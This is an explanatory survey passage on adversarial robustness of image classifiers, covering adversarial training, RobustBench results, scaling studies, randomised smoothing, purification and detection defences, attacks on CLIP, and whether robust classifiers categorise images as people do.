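### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any noise within the budget can cause:

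minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. A typical training step for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Add random noise within the budget to each image.
3. Keep the weights fixed and improve the noise with ten PGD steps of 2/255.
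4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original, correct labels.
5. Keep the noise fixed and change the weights slightly to lower this loss.

The next batch needs new noise because the weights have changed. In step 5, the noise is held fixed, even though new weights would also change which noise is most damaging. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this shortcut if the attack has found the true maximum. PGD finds only a good approximation, so the theorem suggests that the shortcut is reasonable for real networks but doesn't prove it.

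Over many steps, adversarial training pushes a network away from features that noise within the budget can reverse. Suppose a classifier computes the score x₁ + 10x₂, and a positive score means class A. The inputs are pixel values measured from mid-grey, so they can be negative. An image of class A has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.02, which gives a score of 0.7. Ordinary training on this image raises both weights, because both inputs are positive. With a budget of 0.03, an attacker lowers the inputs to 0.47 and −0.01. The second input is now negative, so adversarial training raises the weight of x₁ and lowers the weight of x₂.

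Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each image in a batch. A ten-step PGD attack adds ten of each, though its backward passes take less compute because they don't need gradients for the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

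Faster versions of adversarial training use a single gradient step, but they can fail when larger perturbations are allowed. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, which takes one step from a randomly altered image, with ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, a small network trained with N-FGSM kept 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and one trained with PGD kept 23.78%. At 32/255, accuracy was 0% with N-FGSM and 4.13% with PGD. Even with PGD, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

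### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy in their hardest test in 2017. An early copy of RobustBench's public ranking, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a good result for its time. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 in the same table kept 1.35% or less.

TRADES, a method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), separates two kinds of failure. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 unaltered images correctly and 40 of those withstand the attack, it fails on 60 images under attack. Five were wrong from the start, and the other 55 were right but too close to a boundary. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term in the loss:

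L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) stands for the probabilities the network gives for x, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second rewards giving the same answer with and without noise, and doesn't use the correct label. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy.

The TRADES network reached 53.08%, at a slightly smaller budget of 0.031. However, the new loss may account for little of the improvement. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter reached 53.42% with PGD training alone, mainly by stopping it early, although their network was wider. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows why stopping early helps. When a ResNet-18 trains on PGD examples, its robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight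 changes), then drops considerably as training continues. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

If a network overfits to its training images, more images should help, and they did. *RobustBench* lists several versions of one large network design, WideResNet-70-16, that differ mainly in their training data:

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
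| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and other real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 and images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also differ in other details, so the table doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the data. But the gain of more than 13 points is much larger than any from a new loss function alone. With generated images, even a small PreActResNet-18 reached 58.50%, slightly more than the large network had reached without them. The generators were trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the gain did not require new photographs.

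Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the results to a formula that researchers also use for language models:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E shrink as the generated images become more realistic. According to the fitted formula, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. The previous best networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

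The researchers' tests supported the prediction. A network less than a third the size of the 2023 record holder reached a robust accuracy of 71.59% with the same amount of computation. A larger run, on 500 million training samples, produced a WideResNet-94-16 with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another network, trained only on generated images, still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

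### A ceiling near 90%

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many. The estimate therefore extrapolates far beyond the data, and a better training method would change it.

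The researchers also asked whether the limit comes from the networks or from the images. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled those altered images and got about 64% right on average. If people would also get the other 7,371 right, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The language model GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly, which would give it 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

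Some of the altered images had lost their original content. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly or if one did so with high confidence, and 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the noise had made the images look like another class. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for humans rises to 96.46%.

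This finding undermines the usual assumption that noise within 8/255 never changes what a person sees. CIFAR-10 images have only 32 by 32 pixels, many are ambiguous even without noise, and attacks on robust networks produce noise with more recognisable shapes.

The human figure is rough, though. Three researchers are a small and unusual sample. They did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same images but still made mistakes, which implies that roughly a third of their errors were not caused by the noise. The noise was also designed to fool the network, not people, so 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy in the sense used for classifiers. The two estimates may agree partly by coincidence.

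### The best current scores

The table gives the highest robust accuracy in *RobustBench* for each of its four rankings of adversarial noise.

| Images | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 2023 |

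These were still the standard figures in mid-2026. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) found no model in the ranking newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) gives an ImageNet rank that matches this version of the table. Either progress on the ranking has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting their networks to it. The ImageNet score is for half the L∞ budget of the CIFAR scores, so the two are not directly comparable.

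*VanillaBench* and *RobustBench* rank different networks as the most robust. The top networks on *VanillaBench* use MeanSparse, a method applied after training that removes small variations from the values inside a network. *VanillaBench* reports their accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas *RobustBench* aims to report the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

| Images and norm | Original network | With MeanSparse, in *VanillaBench* | With MeanSparse, in *RobustBench* |
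|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In all four cases, an apparent gain of about 2 points becomes a small loss. *RobustBench* doesn't explain its lower scores, but it invites researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, and the lower scores probably come from one of these. MeanSparse probably made the networks harder for AutoAttack to search without making them more robust.

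To reduce the risk of such errors, *RobustBench* accepts only defences whose input gradients are generally nonzero, whose output is deterministic, and which don't run an optimisation loop to classify an image. Differences in how the test is run can also cause small differences between papers' scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran AutoAttack without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and its scores were about half a point higher than those in the ranking.

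The networks are free to download, and Foolbox can attack them. In an example on the *RobustBench* page, Foolbox's default PGD left a 2019 network with 58% accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks lowered the accuracy to 52%.

A high score also applies only to the norm it was measured under. Scionis and colleagues note that the available benchmarks don't test noise that changes only a few pixels. Bad weather can also be a problem. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network in *RobustBench* got 74.4% right, while three networks trained for L∞ robustness got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an especially bad case for adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

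### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that this can be unavoidable. They described a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature equals y 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. The other d features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of ηy, where η is small.

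Each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the class, but the average of many weak features predicts it well. If η is 3/√d, the mean of this average is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the sign of the average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

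Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on a task they defined, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More data or a better network would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

The proof doesn't show that photographs are like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that the classes in standard image sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues objected instead to how robustness is defined. They argued that the usual training objective requires identical output everywhere within the budget, even where the true class probabilities change, and that this requirement itself reduces accuracy.

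There is some practical evidence that combining two classifiers can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. MixedNUTS, from 2024, mixes the outputs of an ordinary ResNet-152 with those of a robust WideResNet-70-16. In the *RobustBench* ranking, it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The best single network in that ranking, also a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.22% and 42.66%, so MixedNUTS is almost 8 points better on clean images and less than 1 point worse on adversarial ones.

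*VanillaBench* measures how far 186 robust models fall short of ordinary classifiers in clean accuracy. It compares each robust model with the best ordinary classifier for the same images and, where a published accuracy exists, with an ordinary classifier of the same design. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| Images and norm | All robust models, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model | Robust models, against the same design |
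|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 29.5 | 21.2 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The last column is the best estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy. The other two columns also include the effect of newer designs and larger training sets. On ImageNet, for example, the best ordinary model is CoCa, which has a clean accuracy of 91.0% but was trained on far more images than the robust models. Even the last column averages over old and new methods, and many of its accuracies for ordinary models come from published papers with different training settings.

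*RobustBench* results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how much accuracy on ordinary images can fall with adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of zero. A ResNet-50 from 2020 with adversarial training has a clean accuracy of 64.02% and a robust accuracy of 34.96%. The loss of 12.5 percentage points in clean accuracy may not be worthwhile if nobody is likely to attack the system.

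Researchers are still trying to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its training method with nine others from the past five years, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and ranks them by the average of the two accuracies. One of the nine, published in 2023, has 52.10% clean and 24.30% robust accuracy, an average of 38.20%. The average is a questionable measure because it weights the two equally. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network with 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy would average 47.5%. *Robust Alignment* also reports the harmonic mean for some comparisons, which would be zero for that network.

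### Randomised smoothing

All the robust accuracies given so far are upper bounds, because a better attack may lower them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to turn an ordinary classifier into one whose robust accuracy has a guaranteed lower bound. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common label.

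Suppose that the most common label has a probability p of more than one half, and that the random noise has a standard deviation of σ for every pixel value. Then no adversarial noise with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the label that the smoothed classifier returns. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

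The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary. The noise has the same standard deviation, σ, in every direction. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side of a flat boundary, the image is 2.33σ away from it, and an attacker has to move the image that far before half of the copies cross over. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's internal workings, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

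Because p isn't known exactly in practice, Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound with a 0.1% chance of error. This also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound for p is about 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ. A larger σ allows a larger radius, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier images, so clean accuracy falls.

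On ImageNet, their best classifier at an L2 radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%. This means that, apart from a small chance of error in the estimates, at least 49% of the test images keep their correct label against every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented. A score of 59.68% under AutoAttack means that at most 59.68% of the images withstand all noise within the budget.

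However, the guarantees cover only small amounts of noise. On a 224-by-224 colour image, an L∞ budget of 4/255 permits noise with an L2 length of up to 6.1. A guaranteed L2 radius of 1.16 covers all L∞ noise only up to about 0.76/255. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network inside it, and the smoothed classifier needs thousands of predictions for each image.

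### Cleaning images and detecting noise

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the adversarial noise before the image reaches it. PixelDefend, one such defence, lost most of its apparent robustness when Athalye and colleagues attacked the complete system. Newer defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues add random noise to the image and use a diffusion model to remove it, hoping to remove the adversarial noise too. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim attacked such defences with stronger methods and found them considerably less robust than earlier tests had suggested.

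Cleaning an image can stop noise from an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaner or can't compute gradients through it. But long, random computations make attacks slow and gradients unreliable, which can hide weaknesses without removing them. *RobustBench* excludes such defences for this reason, though in principle it allows those with a proof of robustness, such as randomised smoothing.

Detectors, which try to reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly, have also been bypassed. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and Tramèr and colleagues later fooled another by copying the logits of an unaltered image. Both attacks had to take the detector into account, because noise computed for the classifier alone often looks unusual. A detector can therefore catch attackers who ignore it, but its success rate against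 old attacks doesn't predict how well it will do against attackers who know about it.

### Classifiers without a defence

Ordinary training has not made newer classifiers robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%, so the paper used a milder test to tell the models apart. In *RobustBench*, the undefended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both have a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 did little better under PGD.

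The same attacks work on CLIP and similar models, which classify images by comparing them with text. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers and does the same with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". It then picks the text whose list is most similar to the image's. The similarities, multiplied by a constant, act as logits. If the similarity is 0.28 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", and the constant is 100, the logits are 28 and 25. An attacker can compute how each pixel value affects the difference between the logits and run PGD as usual.

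This design makes targeted attacks especially flexible, because the attacker can choose any text as the target. Training on huge numbers of captioned photographs doesn't prevent such attacks, because it doesn't reward the model for withstanding adversarial noise. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), PGD attacks fooled CLIP models. The ImageNet ranking of *RobustBench* includes no image-text models of this kind, so they have no standard score to compare with those of ordinary classifiers.

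### Do robust classifiers sort images as people do?

Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable under small noise, as people's answers are. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks also draw the boundaries between classes where people do. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers.

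The researchers searched for images on which two of the classifiers disagree strongly. An image generator produced candidates, and a gradient-free search adjusted the generator's inputs until one classifier was confident of, say, "lion" and the other of "race car". They made 1,008 such images from eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

| Whose answer predicts a person's choice? | Correct predictions |
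|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images designed to split them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images designed to split two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| The majority of the other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The average in the first row follows from the experiment's design, so it is less damaging than it looks. The two classifiers being compared always give different answers, and a person chooses one of the two, so each choice agrees with exactly one classifier. The average over the four classifiers therefore has to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier matched people far more often than the others, but none did. Even when all ten people agreed about an image, each of the four matched them only about half of the time.

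The 17 other classifiers provide better evidence, because the researchers did not use them to make the images. On average, a classifier agreed with a person on 67.3% of the images, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Two classifiers agreed with each other on only 67.2%, so the classifiers don't share an alternative way of sorting the images.

These findings are consistent with the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training constrains their outputs only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated images can lie far outside that range. But the findings are evidence against using a robustness score as a sign that a network responds to images as people do. Among the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under PGD and agreement with people.
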